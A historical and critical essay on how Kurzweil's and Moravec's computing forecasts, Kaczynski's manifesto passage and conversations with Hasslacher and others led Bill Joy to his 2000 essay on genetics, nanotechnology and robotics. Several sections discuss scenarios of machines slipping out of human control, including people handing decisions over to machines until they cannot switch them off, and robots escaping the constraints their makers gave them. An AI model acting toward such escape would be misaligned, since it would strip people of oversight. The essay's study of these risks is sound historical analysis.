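In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil had offered another explanation for why the doubling time of computing power fell. Every two years, engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip, and each one ran twice as fast. A design that uses both gains becomes four times as powerful in two years, which means it doubles in power every year. Early computers gained mostly from speed, and designers only later learned to exploit the extra transistors by making chips do several calculations at once. If that is why the doubling time fell, it should stop falling once designers fully use both gains. Kurzweil's dates for brain-like computing power allow for this, because he calculated them with a constant doubling time of one year.

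### Twenty million billion calculations a second

Kurzweil estimated the brain's power from its connections. He took 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and assumed that every connection can make 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

Kurzweil called this figure "conservatively high" and noted that other estimates were between ten and a thousand times lower. Moravec's 10¹⁴ is 200 times lower. Kurzweil counted the activity at every connection, much as Sandberg had, while Moravec counted only what an efficient program would need to get the same results.

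The disagreement makes little difference to the dates. A factor of 200 is about 7.6 doublings, which take about 7.6 years if computing power doubles every 12 months and about 11.5 years if it doubles every 18 months.

Kurzweil's date was no later than Moravec's because he assumed a cheaper kind of computing. A neural network is a program or circuit loosely modelled on connected nerve cells. In 1997, $2,000 worth of chips built for neural networks could perform about 2 billion connection calculations a second. Doubling every year for 23 years multiplies that by about 8.4 million, which gives 1.7 × 10¹⁶ a second in 2020, close to his figure for the brain. He did not expect an ordinary $1,000 personal computer to reach that figure until 2025. In 2001 he wrote that neural-network calculations cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones, enough to cancel most of the 200-fold gap between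 his estimate for the brain and Moravec's.

Edward Rothstein, who spoke with Kurzweil at a discussion published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil answered that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by nine years, a millionfold error by seventeen and a billionfold error by twenty-six. At one doubling a year, the delays would be ten, twenty and thirty years, so he was assuming that the doubling time would keep shrinking. As with Moravec's estimate, even a large error adds little delay as long as the growth continues.

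Kurzweil also expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing capacity by about 2010, and he thought the idle computers on the Internet, combined, already exceeded it. He named Jini, a project at Joy's company, among the efforts to use them. If he was right about the Internet, enough hardware for a human mind already existed in 1998, but nobody knew how to program it to think.

### Where the software would come from

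McCarthy, Hanson and Duch had all pointed out in criticizing Moravec that faster hardware does not supply software, and the computer scientist John Holland later made the same point at Stanford. Kurzweil agreed, calling processing power "a necessary but not sufficient condition" in 2001. His main answer was that engineers could copy the software from the brain.

The simplest method was to scan the frozen brain of someone who had just died, layer by layer, as in the plans for mind uploading. Kurzweil thought such scanning was already possible in 1999, though far too slow for a whole brain. Scanners outside the skull could detect the bodies of individual neurons in living tissue, and he expected them to improve along with the computers that process their signals. By 2001 he preferred a third method, which he expected by about 2030, in which billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel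 through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside.

Engineers could use the scans in two ways. To build an intelligent machine, they would work out how each region of the brain processes information and write programs that do the same. They would not need to record every connection, because the wiring within a region repeats. To copy a particular person, they would have to record every connection and its strength, but they could run the copy without understanding how the whole brain works.

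Kurzweil had examples of the first approach. The company Synaptics had made a chip that imitates the retina and the early stages of vision, and by 2001 the researcher Lloyd Watts had a working model of part of the hearing system. Kurzweil cited Moravec and others for the idea that efficient simulations of this kind need about a thousand times less computation than the neurons could theoretically perform. Applying that reduction to the whole brain would lower his own estimate to 2 × 10¹³, below Moravec's. But both examples came from the senses, where researchers know what goes in and roughly what should come out, and neither shows how to copy reasoning or planning.

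He also argued that the brain's design could not be hopelessly complicated, because it has to fit into the human genome. He estimated that the initial design, with repetition removed, takes about 100 million bytes of information, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. The argument limits how much there is to discover, but it doesn't show that people can discover it quickly. Kurzweil himself had compared the genome to a program with no comments and no user manual. By his own account, a brain also becomes more than ten million times more complex by interacting with the world, so a machine built from the initial design would still have to learn.

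Kurzweil's favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project. Critics had said that at its early pace the project would take thousands of years, but faster machines let researchers finish it in about fifteen. However, sequencing a genome means repeating one well-understood operation billions of times, whereas the brain has hundreds of specialised regions, and researchers may have to solve a new problem in each. Kurzweil had measured trends in computer speed and scanner resolution, but not in how quickly scientists come to understand what they scan.

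He also considered another route, training neural networks in combination with other methods until they could understand language. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the twenty-first century, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. He wrote that a machine that reached the human level would "necessarily roar past it" because electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, computers remember facts perfectly, and one machine can pass what it has learned directly to another.

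### The world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099

Kurzweil gave each of four years its own chapter, written in the present tense. The table quotes some of his main predictions.

| Year | Subject | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Hardware | "A $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second." |
| 2009 | Writing | "The majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition" |
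| 2009 | Translation | "Translating telephones are commonly used." |
| 2009 | Transport | "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel." |
| 2009 | Security | "The greatest threat to national security comes from bioengineered weapons." |
| 2019 | Hardware | "Computers are now largely invisible and are embedded everywhere." |
| 2019 | Robots | "Household robots for performing cleaning and other chores are now ubiquitous and reliable." |
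| 2019 | Companionship | "People are beginning to have relationships with automated personalities" |
| 2019 | Intelligence | "There are prevalent reports of computers passing the Turing Test" |
| 2029 | Implants | "Direct neural pathways have been perfected for high-bandwidth connection to the human brain." |
| 2029 | Research | "Significant new knowledge is created by machines with little or no human intervention." |
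| 2029 | Consciousness | "Machines claim to be conscious and these claims are largely accepted." |
| 2099 | Humanity | "There is no longer any clear distinction between humans and computers." |
| 2099 | Bodies | "Most conscious entities do not have a permanent physical presence." |
| 2099 | Lifespan | "Life expectancy is no longer a viable term in relation to intelligent beings." |

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil added that the machines reported to have passed by 2019 would not have met the standards of knowledgeable observers. The publisher of one of his later books gives 2029 as his date for human-level intelligence. He therefore expected it about ten years after the cheap hardware, at the short end of Moravec's range of ten to twenty years.

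The book prices a 2019 computer equal to the brain at $1,000 in the table of contents but $4,000 in the chapter itself, a difference of two years if computing power per dollar doubles annually. Many of the other predictions depend on what people would choose to buy, which cannot be predicted from trends in computing power. They are specific enough for later readers to check, but whether Kurzweil was right about talking computers or smart roads is weak evidence of whether anyone will live as software in 2099.

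### Joining the machines

Kurzweil thought that people would merge with machines through a long series of medical improvements. Surgeons were already treating Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the brain, and about a tenth of deaf people with cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, could hold a conversation over an ordinary telephone. He expected implants for healthy people to follow, first to sharpen the senses and memory and later to help with reasoning. At the *Information Technology Symposium*, he answered the objection that few healthy people would want brain surgery by proposing microscopic robots that would enter through the bloodstream and leave on command.

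Kurzweil saw "no obvious place to stop" because every step would offer a benefit. He expected people to hand over more and more of their thinking to the faster machinery. Well before 2100, they would transfer their whole minds to it, becoming "software, not hardware", and keep backup copies in case of accident.

It is unclear whether anyone would survive this transfer. If a machine scans a living person and starts up the copy, the original is still there and has gained nothing. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil considered replacing the brain a few neurons at a time, so that the patient feels like the same person at every stage. He noticed that the result is the same as making a copy and then destroying the original, and he left the puzzle unsolved. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books asked which of them would own the house, and which could vote, if someone made a million copies of himself,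 a problem Kurzweil had not addressed.

These questions affect how reassuring the forecast is. If a copy is the same person, Kurzweil was describing a way for people to outlive their bodies; otherwise, he was describing a world in which human beings gradually die out while machines with their memories carry on. He acknowledged part of this at the start of the book, writing that people would no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet by the end of the twenty-first century, then adding that this depended on the definition of human.

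Kurzweil expected people who refused to merge with machines to fare badly. In the 2099 chapter, they cannot meaningfully take part in conversations with people who have implants. He also believed that the more technologically advanced group always wins, citing the Neanderthals and the indigenous peoples of the Americas. He wrote that this pattern "may not bode well" once machines surpassed people. Moravec had made a similar point with his example of the marsupials. Kurzweil's solution was for people to merge with the machines.

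### What Kurzweil said about danger before Joy did

More than a year before Joy's essay, Kurzweil had written about dangers from all three of the technologies that Joy would name. In a discussion published as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that one reason he focused on the dangers of technology in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was that critics had faulted his first book for paying them too little attention. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he tells Molly, an imaginary reader who reports back to him from each future date, that he had deliberately kept quiet about biological weapons earlier because he "didn't want to give the wrong person any ideas", but that by 1999 those ideas were already public.

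Kurzweil relied openly on Drexler and on Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, for his account of nanotechnology. Microscopic robots would be useful only in the trillions, and the only affordable way to make that many would be to have them copy themselves. A software fault might then leave them unable to stop. Kurzweil expected engineers to build them largely from carbon, so runaway machines could consume living things for the carbon they contain. Defensive nanomachines might destroy them, but these would have to multiply just as fast and could do great damage themselves.

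Kurzweil compared this danger to cancer in the book, and explained the comparison more fully in *Information Technology Symposium*. When a cell loses the ability to stop copying itself, its descendants inherit the fault. A "non-biological cancer" would be worse, because the machines would be physically tougher than cells and potentially more intelligent. The fuller explanation appeared in the same year as Joy's essay, but the book's warning came before both.

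Kurzweil thought that careful engineering could make such an accident unlikely. Hospitals and airlines already trusted their patients and passengers to very reliable software, and no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by mistake. He admitted that this was "not entirely convincing", and he considered deliberate use a bigger danger. An attacker could program the machines to multiply only within a chosen area, so he would not have to be suicidal to release them.

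His biological warning was closer still to Joy's. In the chapter on 2019, anyone with the knowledge and equipment of a typical graduate student can make a disease agent of enormous destructive power. Molly describes a fictional attack in Oklahoma in 2013, in which a former student releases a flu virus altered to mutate faster. The authorities contaminate their first batches of the antidote, and 16,000 people die. Joy later called this kind of harm "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" because the attacker needs no rare materials or large facilities. The book also reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which Joy quoted in his essay.

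When Molly suggests that people should perhaps stop building intelligent machines, Kurzweil replies, "We can't stop." He argued that economic competition and curiosity would keep the work going, and that the benefits would be too attractive to refuse. This is a reason to doubt that everyone would give up computers or medicine, but a weaker reason to doubt that governments could restrict particular uses. Kurzweil did not claim that governments would be powerless. After the attack in his story, they enforce strict controls on encryption, build more facilities for making antiviral treatments, and give everyone a folding mask the size of a thimble.

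## How the forecasts reached Bill Joy, 1998–2000

Joy met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998 at Telecosm, the technology writer George Gilder's conference, where both were speaking. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had not yet come out. After their sessions, Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over. Kurzweil and Searle continued an argument from the panel they had just been on, which Joy had missed. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster, and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

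Searle's objection matters for mind uploading because, if machines can't be conscious, people who move into them have died. But it doesn't reduce the dangers that later worried Joy, since a robot could take people's jobs or land without being conscious.

Joy wrote that he had heard talk of sentient robots before and had always thought of them as science fiction. He was taken aback to hear it now from an inventor he respected. He already believed that genetic engineering and nanotechnology could remake the world, so only the robots surprised him. At this point he was relying mostly on Kurzweil's reputation, as he had not yet read the argument. That evening, Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of the book. Reading it made Joy more uneasy, and he felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers.

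### The Unabomber's two futures

The passage that troubled Joy most was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a former mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. Kurzweil had reprinted the passage, several paragraphs about intelligent machines, under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and identified its author only on the next page. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had jointly published Kaczynski's 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995 in the hope of stopping the attacks. His brother recognised the style, which led the FBI to him.

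In the passage, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. The machines then do all the work, and people either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them.

Kaczynski thought that if machines made their own decisions, nobody could guess what they would do. He expected people to let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without people handing over power on purpose or machines seizing it. Eventually the decisions that kept society running would be too complex for any human to make intelligently, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

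Kaczynski thought that if people kept control of the machines, the average man might still run his own car and computer, but a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, and a more humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A soft-hearted elite would keep people healthy, give them hobbies and "treat" anyone who was dissatisfied. Life would be so purposeless that the elite would have to re-engineer people to put up with it. Kaczynski thought these people might be happy, but would have the status of domestic animals.

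The argument about drifting into dependence doesn't require a hostile machine or any single foolish decision, so it is harder to dismiss than a story about a robot revolt. Its weakest step is from dependence to loss of control. A city depends on electricity but can still change its power company, because engineers understand the grid and other suppliers exist. People would lose control only if they could no longer judge the machines' decisions or replace the machines. Kaczynski assumed that this would happen once society became complex enough. He also assumed that a tiny elite would control the large systems because, in his view, one already did.

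One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but he still saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He read it as a warning about unintended consequences, and compared these to the resistant bacteria that overuse of antibiotics had produced. He thought such surprises come from systems with many interacting parts, where the effects of any change are hard to predict.

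### Where Kaczynski got his ideas

Kaczynski left an unusually full record of his reading. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) traced the manifesto's ideas through the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from his cabin, and through his later letters from prison. The manifesto's critique of technology comes mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose books on technology, propaganda and revolution Kaczynski had read before he wrote it.

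UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) summarises an earlier study by Fleming that lists the manifesto's main claims. The first is that modern technology is a single, self-perpetuating system that people do not control. The passage about drifting into dependence applies this idea to computers. Kaczynski also claimed that the system would eventually destroy humanity or subordinate it completely, and that only a revolution could prevent this.

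Kaczynski's low opinion of a comfortable life came from popular science. He believed that people need to pursue goals that take effort and to reach them reasonably often. He called this "the power process", a phrase that appears in the passage Joy read. He considered hobbies "surrogate activities", poor substitutes for the struggle to find food and shelter. Fleming traces both ideas to the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Readers who reject these ideas may see nothing terrible in being healthy, well fed and busy with a hobby, but they could still object to living under rulers they can't remove.

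Many of the manifesto's central ideas were already in an essay that Kaczynski wrote in 1972, well before Drexler's first book or the first issue of *Extropy*. None of the thinkers in Fleming's account forecast intelligent machines, and in the passage Kaczynski asked his readers to "postulate" such machines without giving a reason to expect them. Joy could therefore learn from the passage what might go wrong if Kurzweil's forecast was right, but he got no new reason to believe the forecast.

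### Moravec's book and the dinner with Hillis

Joy began handing his friends Kurzweil's book, letting them read the quoted passage, and watching their faces as they discovered who had written it. At around the same time he found Moravec's *Robot*, which gave him more material. He was struck by Moravec's comparison of people with the South American marsupials, which he thought "surprisingly supportive" of Kaczynski.

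In Kaczynski's argument people lose control because they can't manage without the machines, whereas in Moravec's they lose their livelihoods because they can't outbid them. The two are most alike when things go well, since Moravec's citizens, living in comfort on taxes from robot labour, are in much the same position as the contented domestic animals at the end of Kaczynski's passage. Joy called this life "a textbook dystopia", although Moravec was describing a pleasant retirement.

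Joy then flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with Danny Hillis and his wife, Pati. Hillis had cofounded Thinking Machines, which built a powerful parallel supercomputer, and Joy respected his knowledge of computing and physics more than that of anyone else he knew. Joy went through the passages that disturbed him. Hillis answered that people would merge with robots gradually and would get used to it.

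Hillis's reply did not entirely surprise Joy, because Kurzweil's book quotes Hillis as saying that he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200. The reply is unlikely to have reassured Joy, since Hillis did not dispute the forecast, and gradual change was how Kaczynski expected people to lose control. But Hillis's acceptance was only slight confirmation that Kurzweil was right, because he was already one of the people Kurzweil quoted.

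These conversations reminded Joy of a novel he had read almost twenty years earlier, Frank Herbert's *The White Plague*. In it, a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and releases a contagious disease that kills widely but selectively. Joy also thought of the Borg, the part-robot, part-living creatures of *Star Trek*, and wondered why such stories had not worried him before.

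### Why Joy had stopped worrying about nanotechnology

Joy had worried about nanotechnology before. Reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in the mid-1980s left him calm. Drexler described a future in which people could make almost anything cheaply and cure almost any disease, and if that future was coming, Joy saw less need to stay up all night solving present problems. He enjoyed explaining nanotechnology to people new to it, and would set them homework: use it to create a vampire, and for extra credit create an antidote. He evidently saw that the technology could do harm, but he treated the subject as a game.

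Joy was more serious at the first Foresight conference in October 1989. The programme lists his Saturday evening talk as "What could we do with a trillion processors?" According to the Foresight Institute's retrospective, he put this question to the 150 invited participants and admitted that he had trouble imagining the answer.

In his essay Joy calls the talk "The Future of Computation" and quotes one sentence from the version in the 1992 proceedings: "We can't simply do our science and not worry about these ethical issues." He had therefore raised the ethical question in public nine years before he met Kurzweil, though both titles suggest that the talk was mainly about computing. The next afternoon at the conference, Ralph Merkle, the Xerox researcher whose work Kurzweil later used, spoke about controlling machines that copy themselves, the danger that later became central to Joy's essay.

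After the conference, physicists convinced Joy that nanotechnology might not work at all, or at least not soon. He soon moved to Colorado, where he had set up a small research group for Sun, and turned to the Internet software that became Java and Jini. He wrote that he had been "acutely aware" of the dangers, but when he reread *Engines of Creation* ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on them. He had stopped worrying because he thought nobody could build the machines, so he would have reason to worry again if building them became possible.

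### What Hasslacher told him

In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that molecular electronics, which uses individual molecules as the parts of a circuit, was now practical. Joy had known Hasslacher since the early 1980s, and the news changed his mind about computers and nanotechnology.

Until then Joy had thought that Moore's law might run into physical limits by about 2010. Kurzweil predicted in his book that another technology would take over, but Joy was not sure one would arrive in time. If computing power had doubled every eighteen months until 2010 and then stopped growing, the fastest desktop computer would have had about 1/600 of the power Moravec estimated for the brain. So for several months after Telecosm, Joy was alarmed by a forecast that his own view of the chip industry did not support.

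After talking to Hasslacher and to Mark Reed, an electrical engineer who also worked on molecular electronics, Joy expected another thirty years of growth. By 2030, he wrote, personal computers would be a million times as powerful. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. The fastest desktop computers of 1999 ran at about 1,000 MIPS, so

1,000 MIPS × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000,000 MIPS, or 10¹⁵ instructions a second.

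This is ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain but a twentieth of Kurzweil's. Joy thought it would be enough for "the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", but it would be enough for Kurzweil's only with the cheaper neural-network calculations he was counting on.

Hasslacher's news also led Joy to reread *Engines of Creation*. He now judged the dangers greater than Drexler had, and some of Drexler's safeguards seemed naive to him. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years.

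A molecular circuit only has to switch and carry signals, so it is much simpler than an assembler. Joy connected the two because he expected molecular electronics to become enormously profitable within ten years and to draw investment into nanotechnology as a whole. More investment would speed up the work if assemblers were possible, but it would not show that they were, and physicists had told Joy that they might not be.

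Joy relied heavily on Hasslacher's news for two of his premises, that computing would keep growing for thirty more years and that assemblers would arrive within twenty. If Hasslacher was too optimistic, Joy had less reason to expect either.

Joy raised his concerns at two Aspen Institute events before the essay came out. Some of the people he spoke to replied that experts had already written about all this and that his worries were "old hat". He accepted that much had been written but doubted that it had reached people.

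### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil described the meeting at least twice. In *The 21st Century* (Kurzweil, 2001), a talk he gave in November 2000, he placed the bar at Lake Tahoe and confirmed that Searle was there. He had thought his exchanges with Searle would be the controversial part, but Merkle and two other nanotechnology researchers, Robert Freitas and J. Storrs Hall, had instead been chiding him for the conversation that, as he put it, "started Bill on a course that he's still on".

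In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology*, Kurzweil later said that Joy's article came out about eight months after their conversation. Joy wrote that more than a year had passed, and autumn 1998 to April 2000 is about a year and a half. Joy's dates are more reliable, because he was writing much closer to the events and tied them to a particular conference. Kurzweil's shorter timeline goes straight from his book to Joy's article, leaving out Moravec, Hillis and Hasslacher.

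The two men also disagreed about what was in the book. Kurzweil said Joy "picked up on the downside scenarios" in it, while Joy remembered it as describing a utopia and understating the dangers. Both descriptions are fair, since Kurzweil warned about engineered diseases and runaway nanomachines but thought people would probably survive. Joy may not have seen all the warnings at first, because he had only part of the book.

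At least one of Joy's arguments is very close to Kurzweil's. Joy wrote that a person need not be suicidal to release a destructive nanomachine, because its makers could limit it to a certain area. Kurzweil had made the same point in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy cited no source for it. He could have thought of it himself, but he had been giving the book to his friends for months. The sources Joy names are therefore a good guide to what he knew he had borrowed, though the list may be incomplete.

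### The sources Joy named

Joy's sources for the biological danger were thin. He drew on an editorial about crops by his friend Amory Lovins and Hunter Lovins for his discussion of genetic engineering in general. His main concern was that somebody would create a "White Plague", and the only source he named for this was Herbert's novel. He did cite the biologist Matthew Meselson, but on the treaties that ban biological weapons.

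Joy had good grounds for distrusting complex software, having written it for more than twenty years. In the 1990s he had also learned about complex systems from Hillis, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. For the history of the atomic bomb he relied on Richard Rhodes's book *Visions of Technology* and on *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary in which the physicist Freeman Dyson describes the attraction of nuclear weapons for scientists. Joy also quoted Dyson's son George, who had written *Darwin Among the Machines*, a history of ideas about intelligent machines, and who suspected that nature is on the machines' side.

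| Premise | Source that Joy names | What Joy took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent robots are possible by 2030 | Kurzweil, in person and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*; Moravec's *Robot* | The prospect of such robots. Joy based the date on his own forecast of computing power. |
| Robots could displace humans | Moravec's *Robot*; Kaczynski, as quoted by Kurzweil; George Dyson | Moravec's argument from competition, Kaczynski's from dependence, and Dyson's remark about nature |
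| Assemblers are likely within 20 years | Drexler's *Engines of Creation*; Hasslacher | The idea and its dangers from Drexler, and the news about molecular electronics from Hasslacher. Joy names no source for the figure of 20 years. |
| Someone could engineer a plague | Herbert's *The White Plague* | A fictional example of one skilled person causing mass death |
| Computing will grow for another 30 years | Hasslacher and Reed; Joy's own work on chips | A successor to ordinary chips, and first-hand knowledge of Moore's law |
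| Complex software is unreliable | Joy's own career | Long experience of trying to make computers dependable |
| The atomic bomb is a precedent | Rhodes's *Visions of Technology*; *The Day After Trinity* | The failure to prevent an arms race, and the scientists' attitudes to their work |

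## What Joy argued in April 2000

Joy's essay is part argument and part memoir, with detours through Michelangelo, his grandmother's nursing career and the Dalai Lama. The argument itself has six steps:

1. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) can all produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack can multiply.
2. Anyone with the right knowledge can use them, without rare materials or large facilities.
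3. Companies are developing them for profit, so governments can't confine the work to a few secret laboratories.
4. Individuals and small groups could therefore cause destruction on a scale that used to take a state.
5. Defensive shields would fail, or would be as dangerous as the things they guard against.
6. The only realistic course is relinquishment, which means giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some knowledge.

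Joy applied this argument to an engineered plague, runaway nanomachines and robots that succeed the human species, although it fits the robots badly compared with the plague, which it fits well.

### Copying, knowledge and commerce

Joy thought people were so used to scientific breakthroughs that they had missed what was new about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which was that their products could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, "but one bot can become many". He knew about runaway copying from computer networks, where at worst it disabled a machine or brought down the network. Engineered organisms and nanomachines would copy themselves in the physical world and could do damage there.

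He also thought that far more people would be able to use the new technologies. Nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and materials that were almost impossible to obtain, and chemical and biological weapons had usually taken large programmes. Joy expected GNR weapons to need only knowledge, which anyone can copy and which can't be taken back once it is out. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

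Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) for sale and had nothing to gain from publicising the dangers. Each advance, such as a better crop or a new treatment, would look sensible by itself, and the power to do harm would build up without anyone choosing to create it.

Joy's argument involves two kinds of growth at very different speeds. He expected computing power to grow a millionfold by 2030, which requires twenty doublings, one every eighteen months. On nanomachines, he quoted Drexler's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust in days, but he left out the arithmetic that makes such speed conceivable.

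Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reprint that arithmetic from *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined a machine of a billion atoms that puts a million atoms in place every second, so it finishes a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. If only the original machine did any building, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies build copies too, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds:

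10 hours = 36,000 seconds = 36 doublings

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736 machines.

The machines would multiply a millionfold in about five and a half hours, an increase that takes computers thirty years. After ten hours there would be 68 billion of them, but they would still be hard to see because together they would weigh little more than a milligram if their atoms were carbon. By Drexler's reckoning, they would weigh a ton in less than a day.

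Drexler's machines float in a bottle of chemicals, with a constant supply of materials and energy. The calculation shows how little time people would have to respond if the machines kept finding both, but not that they could do so outdoors. Freitas soon published limits on how fast they could spread.

### A plague, gray goo and a robot species

Joy wrote only a few sentences about engineered plagues. He feared that genetic engineering would let somebody create one as a weapon, by accident, or in a terrorist attack. The danger he described required little further technology, because germs already copy themselves and the tools for altering them were already on sale.

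Joy's endnotes cite a talk by the biologist Matthew Meselson, *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (1999), which contains evidence for and against this fear. Meselson warned that biotechnology could "place mass destructive capability in a multitude of hands". But he thought the outcome would depend less on "lone misanthropes", cults and rogue governments than on what the leading states did. He also rejected the idea that biological weapons are easy to develop. By the end of the Second World War, Fort Detrick, the centre of the American programme, had some 250 buildings and about 3,400 employees. And after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked people with nerve gas in 1994 and 1995, there were many hoaxes and a few minor crimes, but not the wave of chemical and biological terrorism that some had feared.

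The size of Fort Detrick is weaker evidence against Joy than it seems. The Americans planned to mass-produce anthrax, which rarely spreads from person to person, so an attacker needs enough to reach every victim. Their factory in Indiana could have filled 500,000 small bombs a month. A contagious virus would do most of the multiplying itself, so an attacker would need less of it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a Soviet open-air test around 1972 in which smallpox drifted onto a research ship and infected one scientist, who passed it to 11 other people. But smallpox is a natural disease, and a state released it. Joy offered no evidence that a small group could design a new plague, or soon would be able to.

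Gray goo is the scenario in which self-copying nanomachines escape and consume the biosphere. Joy thought it could start with "a simple laboratory accident". He also expected people to find destructive uses for nanotechnology more easily than constructive ones. But gray goo required a working assembler, which nobody had invented, and building the first one would probably be very expensive. Knowledge alone would be enough only for people who later copied the design.

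Joy worried that robots would displace people even without an accident or an attacker. He relied on Moravec's argument about competition and Kaczynski's about dependence. He thought it would be "only a small step" from the first intelligent robot to a species of them, able to make improved copies of themselves. That step is small only if robots are easy to make. The chips Joy helped design came from some of the most expensive factories in the world, so his claim that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics need no large facilities is least convincing for robotics. An intelligent program could copy itself over a network without a factory, but Joy had treated copying on networks as a nuisance and did not consider this possibility.

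Joy also objected to what people would lose by joining the robots. If people downloaded themselves into machines, he thought it far more likely that the result would not be human "in any sense that we understand", and that the robots would "in no sense be our children". This contradicts Moravec, who was willing to see humanity end because he regarded the robots as its children. Joy gave no argument about memory or personal identity, so his answer is unlikely to persuade anyone who already shares Moravec's view. But he quoted Drexler's remark that runaway replicators might be "superior" in an evolutionary sense without being valuable. The same is true of robots, which could win a competition with people even if nothing about them was worth the loss.

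Joy said very little about how engineers might design a machine's goals or keep control of it. He quoted Moravec's proposal for laws requiring robot companies to be "nice", and listed Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics in an endnote. He also mentioned science-fiction robots that mutate to escape the ethical constraints their makers gave them. He concluded from his own career that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities", which is a good reason to expect mistakes. But he did not ask what a robot would want, how its makers could find out before releasing it, or whether they could correct it afterwards. He wrote about stopping the work, and his essay offers almost no advice on making robots safer if the work can't be stopped.

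### The odds of extinction

Joy cited two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at at least 30 percent. Kurzweil thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Kurzweil's estimate is a loose impression, since "better than even" could mean 51 percent or 99. Leslie's comes from his 1996 book *The End of the World*. Joy gave no period for it, which makes it hard to interpret. A 30 percent risk within one century is much more alarming than 30 percent over five centuries, or about 7 percent a century.

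According to Joy's endnote, Leslie thought the risk substantially higher for anyone who accepts Brandon Carter's doomsday argument. Its premise is that we should be reluctant to believe we are exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived so far. If humanity dies out soon, the total might be 200 billion, half of whom have already lived. If humanity colonises the galaxy, the total might be 200 trillion, of whom only one in 2,000 has already lived. Someone who reasons as a random member of the whole human race is therefore 1,000 times as likely to find himself this early if humanity dies out soon as he is if it colonises the galaxy. Odds of 30 to 70 on early extinction become 30,000 to 70, a risk of 99.8 percent.

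The result depends on the totals, which are invented here, and on the assumption that people should think of themselves as random members of a group that includes everyone not yet born. Philosophers disagree about that assumption. Leslie wrote that the argument produces no estimate by itself and only revises estimates people reach by considering particular dangers. So even if the argument is sound, the 30 percent ultimately rests on his judgement.

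The physicists who built the atomic bomb had a firmer figure. A calculation by Edward Teller worried them at first because it suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the danger of destroying the world at three in a million, and they went ahead with the test. Leslie's risk is 100,000 times as high, but nobody could calculate it from known physics. Joy did not need a precise number, though, because anyone who cares about human survival as much as he did would want great caution at a risk of 1 percent.

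### Escape and shields

Some people who took these odds seriously wanted to leave Earth and colonise the galaxy with self-copying probes. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the majority of humanity who would be left behind. He also suspected that the colonists would take their problems with them, or find later that the problems had followed.

Drexler had proposed an active shield made of nanomachines, which would act as an immune system for the biosphere by destroying dangerous replicators. Joy objected that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that nothing could prevent this one from attacking the biosphere. He compared such shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had argued that even a local defence would let a few percent of the missiles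 through. In a large attack, those missiles would still cause a catastrophe, and a single replicator that survived the shield could start multiplying again.

Joy wrote only that "similar difficulties apply" to genetics and robotics, and for disease this seems wrong. A shield against a plague would consist largely of vaccines, drugs and early detection, and he gave no reason why developing them should be as dangerous as the plague. These defences can also stop an outbreak without being perfect, because an outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

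### Relinquishment in practice

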